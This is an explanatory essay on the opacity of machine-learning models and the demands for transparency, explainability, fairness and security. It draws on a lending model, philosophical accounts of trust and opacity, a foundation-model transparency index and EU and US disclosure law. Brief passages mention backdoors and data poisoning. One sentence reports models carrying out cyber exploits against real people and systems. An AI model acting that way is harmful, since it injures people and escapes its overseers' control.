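# Why machine-learning models are hard to trust: opacity and the demand for transparent, explainable, unbiased and secure models

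## What does it mean to trust a machine-learning model?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it by hand. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay, doctors use them to help with diagnoses, and judges in some countries consult them when deciding on bail. Most people who use a model or are affected by its outputs cannot inspect how it works, and its developers often understand it only in part. Critics usually ask for models to be transparent, explainable, unbiased and secure. A model is transparent if information about its data, design, tests and use is available, and explainable if a person can get an understandable and true account of why it produced a given output. It is unbiased if it does not systematically differ in how it treats groups of people or in the errors it makes about them, and secure if it is protected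 against anyone who tries to make it misbehave. These four demands are based on a view of what it means to trust a model and why people so often lack good grounds to do so.

### How a model gets from data to a prediction

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes how the models behind today's chatbots instead learn a task from examples, with a training procedure adjusting the numbers inside them, called weights, when they make mistakes. Much smaller models work on the same principle, and a lender's model is a convenient example.

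Suppose a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will default, that is, fail to repay, and knows three things about each applicant: income, existing debt and postcode. A traditional choice is logistic regression. It multiplies income and debt by a weight each, adds a further weight for the postcode and a constant, and converts the sum *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

*z* = constant + (income weight × income) + (debt weight × debt) + postcode weight

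*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training sets the weights, so nobody has to decide how heavily debt should count. Developers gather the records of past borrowers, some of whom repaid and some of whom defaulted. Starting from arbitrary weights, the training program computes a probability for every past borrower, compares it with what that borrower did, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking.

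Suppose training produces a constant of −1 and weights of −0.4 for each 10,000 of income, +0.5 for each 10,000 of debt and +0.3 for one postcode (the figures are invented). An applicant from that postcode who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000 gets *z* = −1 − 1.6 + 1 + 0.3 = −1.3, which makes the probability of default about 21 per cent. If the same person lived in a postcode with a weight of −0.3, the probability would be about 13 per cent. A lender that refuses everyone above 20 per cent would refuse this applicant only at the first address.

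After training, the model applies its finished weights to new people, a step engineers call inference. In bank lending, the weights stay fixed until the developers launch an update, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that the US nonprofit drew up with a group of banks. The prediction is separate from the lending decision. On the common American scale from 300 to 850, where a higher score means a lower risk, a lender might approve everyone at 700 or above, refuse everyone below 600 and review the rest more closely. Even a good prediction doesn't guarantee what a particular applicant will do. If an accurate model gives each of a hundred applicants a 13 per cent chance of default, about thirteen of them will default.

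Anyone with a calculator can follow the formula above, but lenders are adopting less transparent models because these tend to predict better. Debt may raise the risk gently up to a threshold and steeply beyond it, and a missed payment on a rarely used card may mean less than one on a card in daily use. Logistic regression handles such patterns only if developers build them in by hand, usually by splitting applicants into fewer than a dozen segments. Models built from many decision trees or layered neural networks learn them automatically and may end up with hundreds of variations on the scoring rule. In earlier simulations, FinRegLab found that machine learning raised approval rates by as much as 4 per cent, which at 2023 levels would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. However, fewer people can tell how these models reach their answers, though complexity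 is only one reason a model can be opaque.

### Who depends on the lender's model, and who chose to

Whether a person can make sense of a model depends partly on their role. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sorted the people around a machine-learning system into six roles: those who create the system, operate it, make decisions with it, are subject to those decisions, supplied the training data, or examine the system from outside. One of their worked cases is a loan application. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the same roles to a bank and includes the past borrowers whose repayment data trained the model.

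The lender chose the model. The lender loses money when a borrower defaults, and loses a customer when it turns away someone who would have repaid. But it may not have built the model. Many smaller banks buy models from vendors, and they are legally responsible for those models just as they would be for their own. FinRegLab reports that some vendors give banks detailed accounts of their models and tests, while others share far less, citing competition and intellectual property.

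The loan officer enters the application, receives the score and faces the customer. The officer's employer chose to use the model, and may also have decided how much the officer is told about it. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a study of banks and their supervisors, describes a bank whose staff saw a traffic-light colour for each mortgage. The model was a logistic regression with around ten variables, which is among the easiest kinds to interpret, but the bank withheld the details from staff so that they could not game it.

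The loan applicant risks being wrongly refused or charged too high an interest rate, and can hardly be said to have chosen this. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that members of the public are subject to AI rather than users of it, and that it makes little sense to talk of their adopting it or consenting to it. An applicant can go to another lender, but that lender may well use a model too.

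The regulator, which also did not pick the model and loses nothing on a bad loan, must judge whether the lender obeys the law. It can do that only as well as it can find out what the model does.

So only one of the four chose to rely on the model. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, see the same pattern across computing. People who use a system place "implicit trust" in it. The more essential the system is, the less choice they have about this, and sometimes another party, such as an employer, chooses for them. Everyone who did not build the model is an outsider to it, and that can include the lender.

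### Trust, trustworthiness and warrant

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define the loose term "trust" more precisely, starting from trust between people. One person trusts another if they believe that the other will act in their interest and they accept being vulnerable to what the other does. For models, the paper replaces "in their interest" with something more definite, a contract. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe that the model can keep it and they accept being vulnerable to what the model does.

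To be vulnerable, a person has to perceive a risk, meaning an outcome they regard as both unwelcome and possible. For the loan officer, that outcome is a default on a loan the model recommended, and for the applicant it is a wrongful refusal. Someone who perceives no risk is not trusting the model in this sense. If a study pays volunteers a flat fee to sort made-up loan files, asking them whether they trust the model does not measure trust, because they have nothing to lose.

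The contract can be any expectation that a person might hold the model to, not just a legal document. Jacovi and colleagues take this idea from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant, though they want the contract stated openly. A loan officer could reasonably trust a model to rank applicants by risk better than the old scorecard did, but doubt that it avoids disadvantaging applicants because of their race. These are separate contracts, so saying that someone trusts a model is incomplete without specifying what they trust it to do. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adopts this definition and calls the set of contracts that a system has to meet its "trustworthiness profile".

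Even the contract "the model is correct" is hard to define. Suppose a model is right for half of all applicants, no better than a coin toss. Someone then discovers that it is right for 70 per cent of salaried applicants and 30 per cent of self-employed ones, with the two groups applying in equal numbers. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but an officer can now trust it on some applications. Jacovi and colleagues conclude from a case like this that what people call trust in a model's correctness is really confidence that they can tell where it will be right and where it will be wrong.

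Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, while trustworthiness is the model's ability to keep the contract. An officer may trust a poor model and misuse it, or ignore a good one. Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A company with a large budget will tend to produce both a polished interface and an accurate model, but the interface does not make the model more accurate. If the officer trusts the model because of the interface, that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because the officer would have trusted a bad model just as much.

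Distrust works the same way. It includes a belief that the model may break the contract, so it is more than the absence of trust. The officer who knows that the model fails on self-employed applicants and overrides it for them has warranted distrust, which Jacovi and colleagues count as a good result.

Warranted trust can arise in two ways. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding the model's true reasoning, which must also agree with the person's existing idea of good reasoning. An officer who reads the weights given above will find that debt raises the risk and income lowers it, as experience suggests, and may gain some intrinsic trust. The postcode weight may then reduce that trust. An applicant who has no idea how a lender should judge risk gains no intrinsic trust, however simple the formula is.

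*Extrinsic* trust comes from evidence of how the model has performed, such as its results on test cases with known answers, its record in actual use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined it. The person is trusting the evaluation, so it has to resemble the cases the model will face. The cases in a lender's evaluation may differ from future ones. FinRegLab warns that accuracy can drop quickly after a shock such as a pandemic. Lenders also learn whether somebody repaid only if they lent the money, so their records contain few applicants of the kind they used to refuse.

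### A test for warranted trust

Asking people whether they trust a model cannot show whether their trust is warranted, since they may report the same trust because the interface is good or because the model is. Because warranted trust is defined by its cause, Jacovi and colleagues propose a causal test. Researchers measure how much people trust the model, change its real quality by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle, and then measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of the original trust was warranted.

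A lender could try this on closed files, where no applicant would be harmed. Officers judge a few hundred old applications, first alone and then with the model's prediction, and learn after each one how the loan turned out. The lender records how often they switch from their own judgement to the model's. It then replaces the model with a copy whose weights have been damaged, keeps the screen the same, and continues the test. If the officers still defer to the model as often, their trust never depended on its quality. Old files carry no risk for the officers, so the lender would have to give them something to lose, perhaps a bonus that depends on correct decisions.

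Only a party that controls the model can run such a test, so the applicant cannot. The test is also more a proposal than an established method. Jacovi and colleagues themselves call the evaluation of warranted trust underdeveloped. They cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who had some grasp of the mathematics, came to trust models without warrant.

### The argument that users must take a model on someone's word

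One common source of confidence falls outside these definitions. The officer may trust the model because they trust the company that made it. Jacovi and colleagues class this as trust between people, by proxy, and hold that their notion of warrant does not apply to it. According to the usual complaint about machine-learning models, this is the only kind of trust that most people are in a position to have. Written out as an argument, with "user" covering anyone who relies on a model or whom it judges, the complaint runs:

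1. The model's errors can harm the user.
2. The user cannot see the model's workings, or cannot follow them.
3. The user has no independent way to check how well the model works.
4. Therefore the user must take it on someone's word that the model works as it should.

The applicant fits all three premises. They can lose the loan because of a wrong prediction. They do not know the model's weights, and if the model consists of several hundred branching rules, a printout of it would hardly help. They also have little means of checking the model, because they see only the decision on their own application and, if refused, never find out whether they would have repaid.

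The conclusion is supposed to follow because the premises exclude both kinds of warranted trust. Premise 2 rules out intrinsic trust, because the user cannot compare the model's reasoning with their own idea of good reasoning. Premise 3 rules out extrinsic trust, or at least any based on evidence the user can verify. An expert's opinion may still be available, but the user would have to take the expert's word for it too.

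In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) state the third premise, that outsiders have to take developers' test results for closed models at face value. A dishonest developer could invent the numbers, or test one model and serve customers a cheaper one. To confirm a claim about accuracy or bias, a user would need to know that the developer ran the test, that the model scored as stated, and that the same model is producing the outputs now.

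For large language models, the kind behind chatbots, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists what users of a closed model trust its developer for. They trust that the service runs the advertised model, that the training process was safe, that nobody slipped in a malicious capability, and that later updates will not change how the model behaves. Zingg and colleagues argue that users still depend on the developer for some of this even when it publishes the weights, the data and the training code. A small bank that rents its scoring model from a vendor that discloses little about it is in much the same position as the user of a closed chatbot.

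The four demands address different premises. Transparency is meant to remove the first half of premise 2, that the user cannot see the model's workings. It also bears on premise 3, since a person who has the data, the test results or the weights has something to check. Explainability is meant to remove the other half of premise 2, that the user cannot follow what they see.

Freedom from bias and security both concern premise 1. If the postcode weight leads the model to overstate the risk of applicants from one ethnic group, correcting this spares that group those errors. Security is meant to protect users from errors that somebody causes on purpose, for instance through a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the person who planted it can trigger. An unbiased and secure model would still make mistakes, so users would be less exposed to error but not free of it. Both properties also depend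 on premise 3. "Unbiased" and "secure" are contracts in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, and an applicant who cannot check whether the model fulfils them has to rely on the lender's word for those too.

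## What makes a model opaque, and to whom?

A model is opaque to anyone who cannot know how it gets from input to output, which can happen for different reasons. A lender may keep its model's parameters secret from a loan applicant, or the applicant may see them but not know enough statistics to understand them. Even the lender's own statisticians, who have both the parameters and the expertise, may be unable to explain why a model with hundreds of decision trees rejected the applicant. Publishing the parameters would end the secrecy but would not help the statisticians explain the decision.

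### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch

The sociologist Jenna Burrell separated these cases in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), an article that much of the later writing on opacity refers to.

Some models are opaque because companies deliberately hide them from competitors or from people who might game them. One bank, for example, kept its ten-variable mortgage model secret from its own staff. A company can fix this kind of opacity by disclosing the model to everyone or, where that would reveal too much, to an auditor who promises confidentiality.

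A model can be opaque to people who lack the skill to read it. Most people cannot read code or statistics, so they learn nothing from a model that a company discloses. Education would solve this problem. A less ambitious solution is for a journalist or adviser to read the model for them.

Burrell's remaining form of opacity comes from a mismatch between optimisation over many dimensions and human reasoning. Each weight is one dimension, and a model may have billions. Training does not require a weight to represent anything a person would accept as a reason. People weigh a handful of considerations at a time and expect each to mean something. Neither disclosure nor education removes this mismatch. Burrell's suggestions for it are more modest, such as using simpler models or keeping machine learning out of some decisions.

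The causes of opacity are separate, so removing one leaves the others in place. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, cites COMPAS as an example of a model that is a black box only because its owner keeps it proprietary. Its documentation suggests that the computation is simple enough to follow, so disclosure would remove most of the opacity for anyone who knows some statistics. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of some large language models, but even experts cannot follow the computation by reading them.

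### A spam filter with every number in view

To examine the mismatch by itself, Burrell needed a model that had no secrets and that she had the skill to read. She used a small spam filter trained on example e-mails. It ignores the order of the words and registers only which of 1,899 listed words an e-mail contains. Every listed word has a weight, and the filter adds them up:

score = constant + the weights of all listed words that occur in the e-mail

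If the score is above zero, the e-mail goes to the spam folder. This is almost the same formula as the lender's logistic regression, with 1,899 terms instead of three.

Anyone can look up the filter's weights, and that is enough to answer some questions. E-mails promising a share of a Nigerian fortune are a notorious kind of fraud, so a filter might learn to treat every mention of Nigeria as a sign of spam and block honest mail from Nigerians. Burrell could check this by looking up the weight of "Nigeria", which is close to zero, so the word hardly changes the score. But this check doesn't cover other words that Nigerian writers may use more often than others do.

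The word "our", by contrast, has a weight of about 0.50, one of the largest in the list. In an invented example, an e-mail contains seventy of the listed words and scores 0.3. Without "our" it would have scored −0.2 and reached the inbox. So the filter did block the e-mail because of "our", but that would be an odd explanation to give the sender, since honest people write "our" all the time. Removing two other words with weights of 0.2 each would also have let the e-mail through, so "our" is not the only possible explanation, and a complete one has to add up all seventy weights.

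A person usually recognises a fraudulent e-mail by its story: a stranger offers a large sum but wants something small first. The filter discards word order, so it loses the story. Its weights describe exactly what it did, but this explanation remains unsatisfying because people don't mean that kind of calculation when they talk about judging an e-mail.

### A network that comes out differently each time

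Each weight in the spam filter at least belongs to a word, but the weights in Burrell's other example, a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, have no such obvious meaning. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel. Each "hidden unit" in its middle layer computes its own weighted sum of these values, and the last layer combines the hidden units' outputs into a score for each digit from 0 to 9.

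Burrell looked at what the hidden units respond to and found that they do not divide up the job as a person probably would, with one unit for closed loops, another for horizontal bars and another for diagonal strokes. When the network is trained again on the same data, its hidden units come out different, because training starts from random weights and many combinations of weights give about the same error. The task therefore does not determine what any one unit does. Two hidden units can even swap places, along with their connections, without changing any output.

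An engineer who had worked out the role of every hidden unit would have to start again after the next training run. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that if developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

Hidden units are features that the network constructs for itself, whereas people used to construct features by hand. In an example from *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026), a psychiatrist helping to build a model might choose to measure the thickness of the brain's cortex in each scan, and could defend that choice by the standards of the field. When a network extracts its own features from the raw scan, it is hard to tell whether they reflect anything a psychiatrist would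 consider relevant. Similarly, a credit analyst at a bank can defend using the ratio of debt to income, but a network might replace that ratio with some unnamed combination of forty variables.

Models built from many decision trees are more opaque than the spam filter but less opaque than the neural network. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses two terms from the philosopher John Zerilli that help describe the difference. A many-tree model is *intelligible*, unlike a neural network, because a person could in principle decipher every relationship in it, one branch at a time. But neither model is *fathomable*, because nobody can grasp straight away how the whole produces its outputs.

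### What a person would have to know

Burrell sorted opacity by its causes. Some years earlier, the philosopher Paul Humphreys had defined opacity itself, with computer simulations in mind. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for judging the result. By this definition, opacity depends on the person as well as the process, and can change as the person learns more.

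What counts as relevant varies too. Humphreys observes that one mathematician may consider a step in a proof essential to justifying a theorem, while another finds it too trivial to write down. Relevance also depends on what a person wants to find out. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, argues that someone who asks why a bank rejected their credit card application wants a justification, not just a chain of causes. An engineer looking for a programming error wants the causes. So the same model can be transparent for one purpose and opaque for another, as the spam filter was for the question about Nigeria and the question about a single blocked e-mail.

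Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. *Solving the Black Box Problem* takes "impossible" to mean practically rather than logically impossible, because time, money and computing power are limited. Nothing in the mathematics of a simulation is hidden, but people cannot work through all of it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody would know how to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

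Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to Humphreys's emphasis on the speed of computation. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards. The real obstacles are the length of a program and the interactions between its steps. Checking every step of a long program might take more than a lifetime, and someone who managed it could still fail to see how the steps work together.

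Creel distinguishes three things that a person might know about a program:

- The algorithm, meaning the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Creel calls this functional transparency.
- How the code carries out that algorithm, which Creel calls structural transparency.
- What happened in one particular run, on a particular machine with particular data, or run transparency.

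Knowing a program's algorithm does not guarantee knowing whether the code implements it correctly, and knowing both does not guarantee knowing what happened in a particular run. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were meant to compute, but scientists on the Dark Energy Survey discovered coding errors in them only when they compared the results. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits of the stored data, so a run can go wrong even when the algorithm and the code are correct. A run of a bank's model can also go wrong if a clerk types an applicant's income into the field for debt, and studying the model's weights would not reveal that mistake.

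### What the developers of a large language model know

Today's language models have billions of weights or more, and their developers can access all of them. The developers know more about a model at some of Creel's levels than at others.

Creel points out that there are two algorithms to know, the one that does the learning and the one that the model ends up with. Developers know the learning algorithm thoroughly. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program its central step, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. But nobody wrote the algorithm that the model has learned, and it exists only as a pattern in the weights. Duede remarks that all the weights, "billions as there may be", are open to inspection, yet people still cannot interpret them in terms of what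 the model is about.

The gap matters because a model can score well using an algorithm that its developers would reject. Ratti describes how a network may classify medical scans as cancer or no cancer using non-medical information accidentally left in the images. The developers would know the network's accuracy but might not know that its classifications weren't based on the tumour.

Researchers disagree about whether developers know how the code carries out the learned algorithm. Creel allows that they do in one sense, at least for smaller networks, since they can trace how each artificial neuron responds to an input. Duede denies it, arguing that nobody can see how the weights realise the algorithm. The disagreement is partly about words. Any competent engineer can read the short code that multiplies inputs by weights, but nobody can tell how those multiplications add up to, say, translating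 a sentence or declining a request.

Developers can know a single run of a model almost completely, because they can record the input and every intermediate number. But the record is too long for a person to check by hand. If a model uses 100 billion weights to produce one word fragment, with about one multiplication per weight, a person checking one multiplication per second without a break would need more than 3,000 years to check that fragment.

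Models can be opaque even to their developers. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Researchers have since made progress in reading the internals of such models, but in December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from its long-term goal of fully understanding their mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts much of its effort into finding out why the company's own models misbehaved, for instance when they carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems. Anthropic has to investigate this conduct after the event, even though it trained the models and holds their weights.

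The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most of the advanced models, and least about models that companies use only internally. Developers could end much of this ignorance by publishing more. Müller calls this kind of opacity "shallow". For example, a bank might tell a customer that "the system has decided" even though the bank could find out the reasons.

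A developer's claims about a model are reliable only if the developer is honest and knows the facts. When a vendor tells a small bank which data it trained a model on, or how the model scored in tests, the vendor can know these things, so the bank only has to worry about the vendor's honesty. If the vendor says why a large neural network refused a certain applicant, honesty isn't enough, because the vendor may not know the reason either.

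### Opaque to some people or to everyone

Doboszewski and Elder call opacity "perspectival" when it arises only for some users of an algorithm, and distinguish it from opacity due to complexity, which affects all users equally. Opacity due to secrecy or lack of skill is perspectival. The mismatch Burrell described seems to affect everyone, but it is less clear whether it must always do so.

Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because a given user lacks the skill or time to examine them, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human is in a position to understand them. They say a system could be opaque in principle because the mathematics behind it is not yet known, because people cannot identify what its layers mean, or because it can rewrite its own program while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was in use. They conclude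 that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

Wood and Rebera show that nobody understands these systems at present, which is serious, but not that they are impossible to understand in principle. People may later work out the mathematics and the meaning of the layers, which nobody knows yet. A system that rewrites itself could keep a record of its changes, and a lender's model whose weights stay fixed between updates does not have this problem.

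Müller has a better candidate for permanent opacity, though it concerns data more than decisions. Suppose a bank removes the names from its loan records and asks an expert whether anyone could still identify the borrowers. The expert can test the methods known today, but a future method or a combination with another dataset might reveal more, and one rare detail can be enough to identify a person. Müller calls this "deep opacity" because even perfect expert knowledge would not remove it. The argument depends on the question being open-ended, so it does not apply to asking how a finished model reached one decision about one applicant.

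In his later work, Humphreys was pessimistic about neural networks, arguing that the computer, not the human builders, constructs the details of their internal representations. Ratti accepts much of this but replies that scientists keep control over other parts of their work with such models. Similarly, a lender can choose the training data, the approval cut-off and the cases that a person must review, regardless of what happens inside the network.

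In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, proposes as a working hypothesis that much of the networks' apparent disorder came from flawed designs and weak tools. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an older image-recognition network. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

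If he is right, much of the opacity that seemed to hold for everyone was temporary. But understanding the neurons is only part of understanding a decision, which depends on how a great many of them combine. Burrell's spam filter has 1,899 inputs, all ordinary words with known weights, yet she could not give a satisfying reason why it blocked a particular e-mail.

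## What are outsiders told, and what can they demand by law?

Companies could end the opacity that comes from secrecy, but most disclose some things about their models and withhold others. The law forces them to disclose a little more and, in some cases, entitles people to an explanation of a model's decision about them. These rights differ between the EU and the United States, and the EU's rules changed during 2026.

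### What the developers of large models disclose

The most systematic measurement of disclosure covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build into chatbots and other products. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving a developer one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and the remaining 36 cover how people use it and how the developer responds to problems.

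The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, they searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

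The average came to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 31 and 46. Companies disclosed much less on some topics than on others:

| Topic | What the indicators ask for, among other things | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | Size, languages, outside access | 15% |
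| Usage | How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power | Amount, energy, water | 26% |
| Impact | Products and organisations that use the model | 29% |
| Acquisition of data | Licensed sources, pay of data workers | 31% |
| Risks | Results of risk tests before release | 32% |
| Release | Terms of use, log of changes | 69% |
| Safeguards for those who build on the model | Protection against attacks, advice on responsible use | 75% |

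None of the 13 companies discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. A model trained on the test questions may do well on them but badly on new ones, so without this figure an outsider can't tell how well a high score predicts performance on new questions.

The points measure disclosure, not quality, so a company with a poor model can score well. Every indicator also counts the same, so a company gets as many points for naming its supplier of computing power as for describing its training data fully enough for someone else to assemble the same data.

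In 2024 the average was 58, but the two figures are hard to compare. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically optimised. The set of companies also changed, and the share that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent to 30, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This affects the comparison because reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those the researchers had to compile.

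The 17-point fall therefore doesn't measure how much more secretive the industry became, but some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens (roughly, word fragments), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. A year later neither company disclosed this information. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven lost points, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16 despite the stricter rules. The 2025 edition was still the latest in December 2026.

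### Model cards and system cards

Developers put much of what they disclose into a model card, a short document that accompanies a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card describes what the model is for, how and on what data its developers tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. A card for the lender's model might state that it predicts default on personal loans, that nobody should use it for business loans, and that it makes more mistakes about self-employed applicants.

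A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. For the most advanced models, it also reports tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks.

The developer writes these documents, chooses their contents and is usually the only one to vouch for them. Readers can check some of them. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat them. Four published the results of risk tests when they released the model, and only IBM made such tests repeatable. Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks.

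The cards also leave a lot out. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. A later card may contain less than an earlier one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated classifiers detect misuse and how the company warns, suspends or bans users, but its card for the later o3 model gave much less detail on enforcement.

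### Releasing weights without releasing the data

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model. Outsiders can then test it as often as they like, examine its internal activity, and keep a copy that no update will change. But the weights don't show which data the developer collected, what it filtered out, or whether the test questions were among the training examples. To learn that, outsiders need the data or a detailed description of it, and to repeat the training they also need the code.

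Developers of open-weight models score higher on average in the Index, but their scores vary widely. IBM and AI21 Labs scored 95 and 66, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, scored 32, 31 and 26. Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights. Only IBM published code that others could use to both train and run its model.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires of an open source model. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, so full release is possible, at least for a public body with no competitors.

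### Developers' reasons for secrecy

The most common reason companies give for withholding information is competition. Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that how much computing power it used, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could reveal its methods to rivals.

Wan and colleagues reply that competition can't explain why companies differ so much, and conclude that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. IBM, for example, earned all 34 points for what went into its model, and disclosed that the model had cost about $10 million. But IBM's model is small, with 8 billion weights, which weakens the example. A company that spends far more on a leading model has more to lose by disclosing such details, and the developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about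 it.

Companies also cite misuse as a reason to withhold information. Google fears that people who know its data sources could poison them by planting manipulated examples for the model to learn from, and that technical details could help attackers reverse-engineer its models. This is a good argument against publishing certain details, but a weaker one against describing them in general terms. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level weakens security little or not at all. The fear of misuse also doesn't explain why a company would withhold how much water it used.

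Companies also have legal reasons for secrecy, although they seldom state them. Authors and publishers are suing developers over copyright, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A published list of data sources would help the next plaintiff, and a published risk assessment might help someone the model has harmed. But this secrecy conflicts directly with outsiders' interests, because a novelist who can't find out whether a developer copied her book has little chance of enforcing her rights.

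### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026), and penalties followed a year later. Developers can comply by signing a code of practice that 13 independent experts wrote, or by showing in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. By late 2025, seven of the companies in the Index, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the whole code. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and AI21 Labs had not signed.

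Companies that sign the code fill in a standard form about each model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. The EU's AI Office can request the form, and businesses that build the model into their products receive part of it, but most of it is not meant for the public. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess severe risks and report on them to the AI Office. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing more.

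One duty does benefit the public directly. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it signed the code. The AI Office's template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites. Companies disclose least about training data, so Wan and colleagues expect this rule to raise scores in later editions of the Index. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the code.

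California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of those risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. They can be fined for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers some reason to believe what they publish about it. But companies may black out trade secrets and security details, and the law doesn't require them to describe their training data.

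### The EU's right to an explanation

Neither the code nor SB 53 helps the loan applicant, because a lender's model for predicting default is not a general-purpose model and needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power. Applicants in the EU have to rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people whose personal data a company processes.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic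 involved".

Credit agencies could once avoid these articles by arguing that they only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders, or by calling the calculation a trade secret. SCHUFA, a German agency, used both arguments. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her her score and outlined its method, but would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them.

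The German court that heard her case saw a gap in the law, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score since it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The court asked for a ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit (CJEU, 2023). The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the ruling may not apply.

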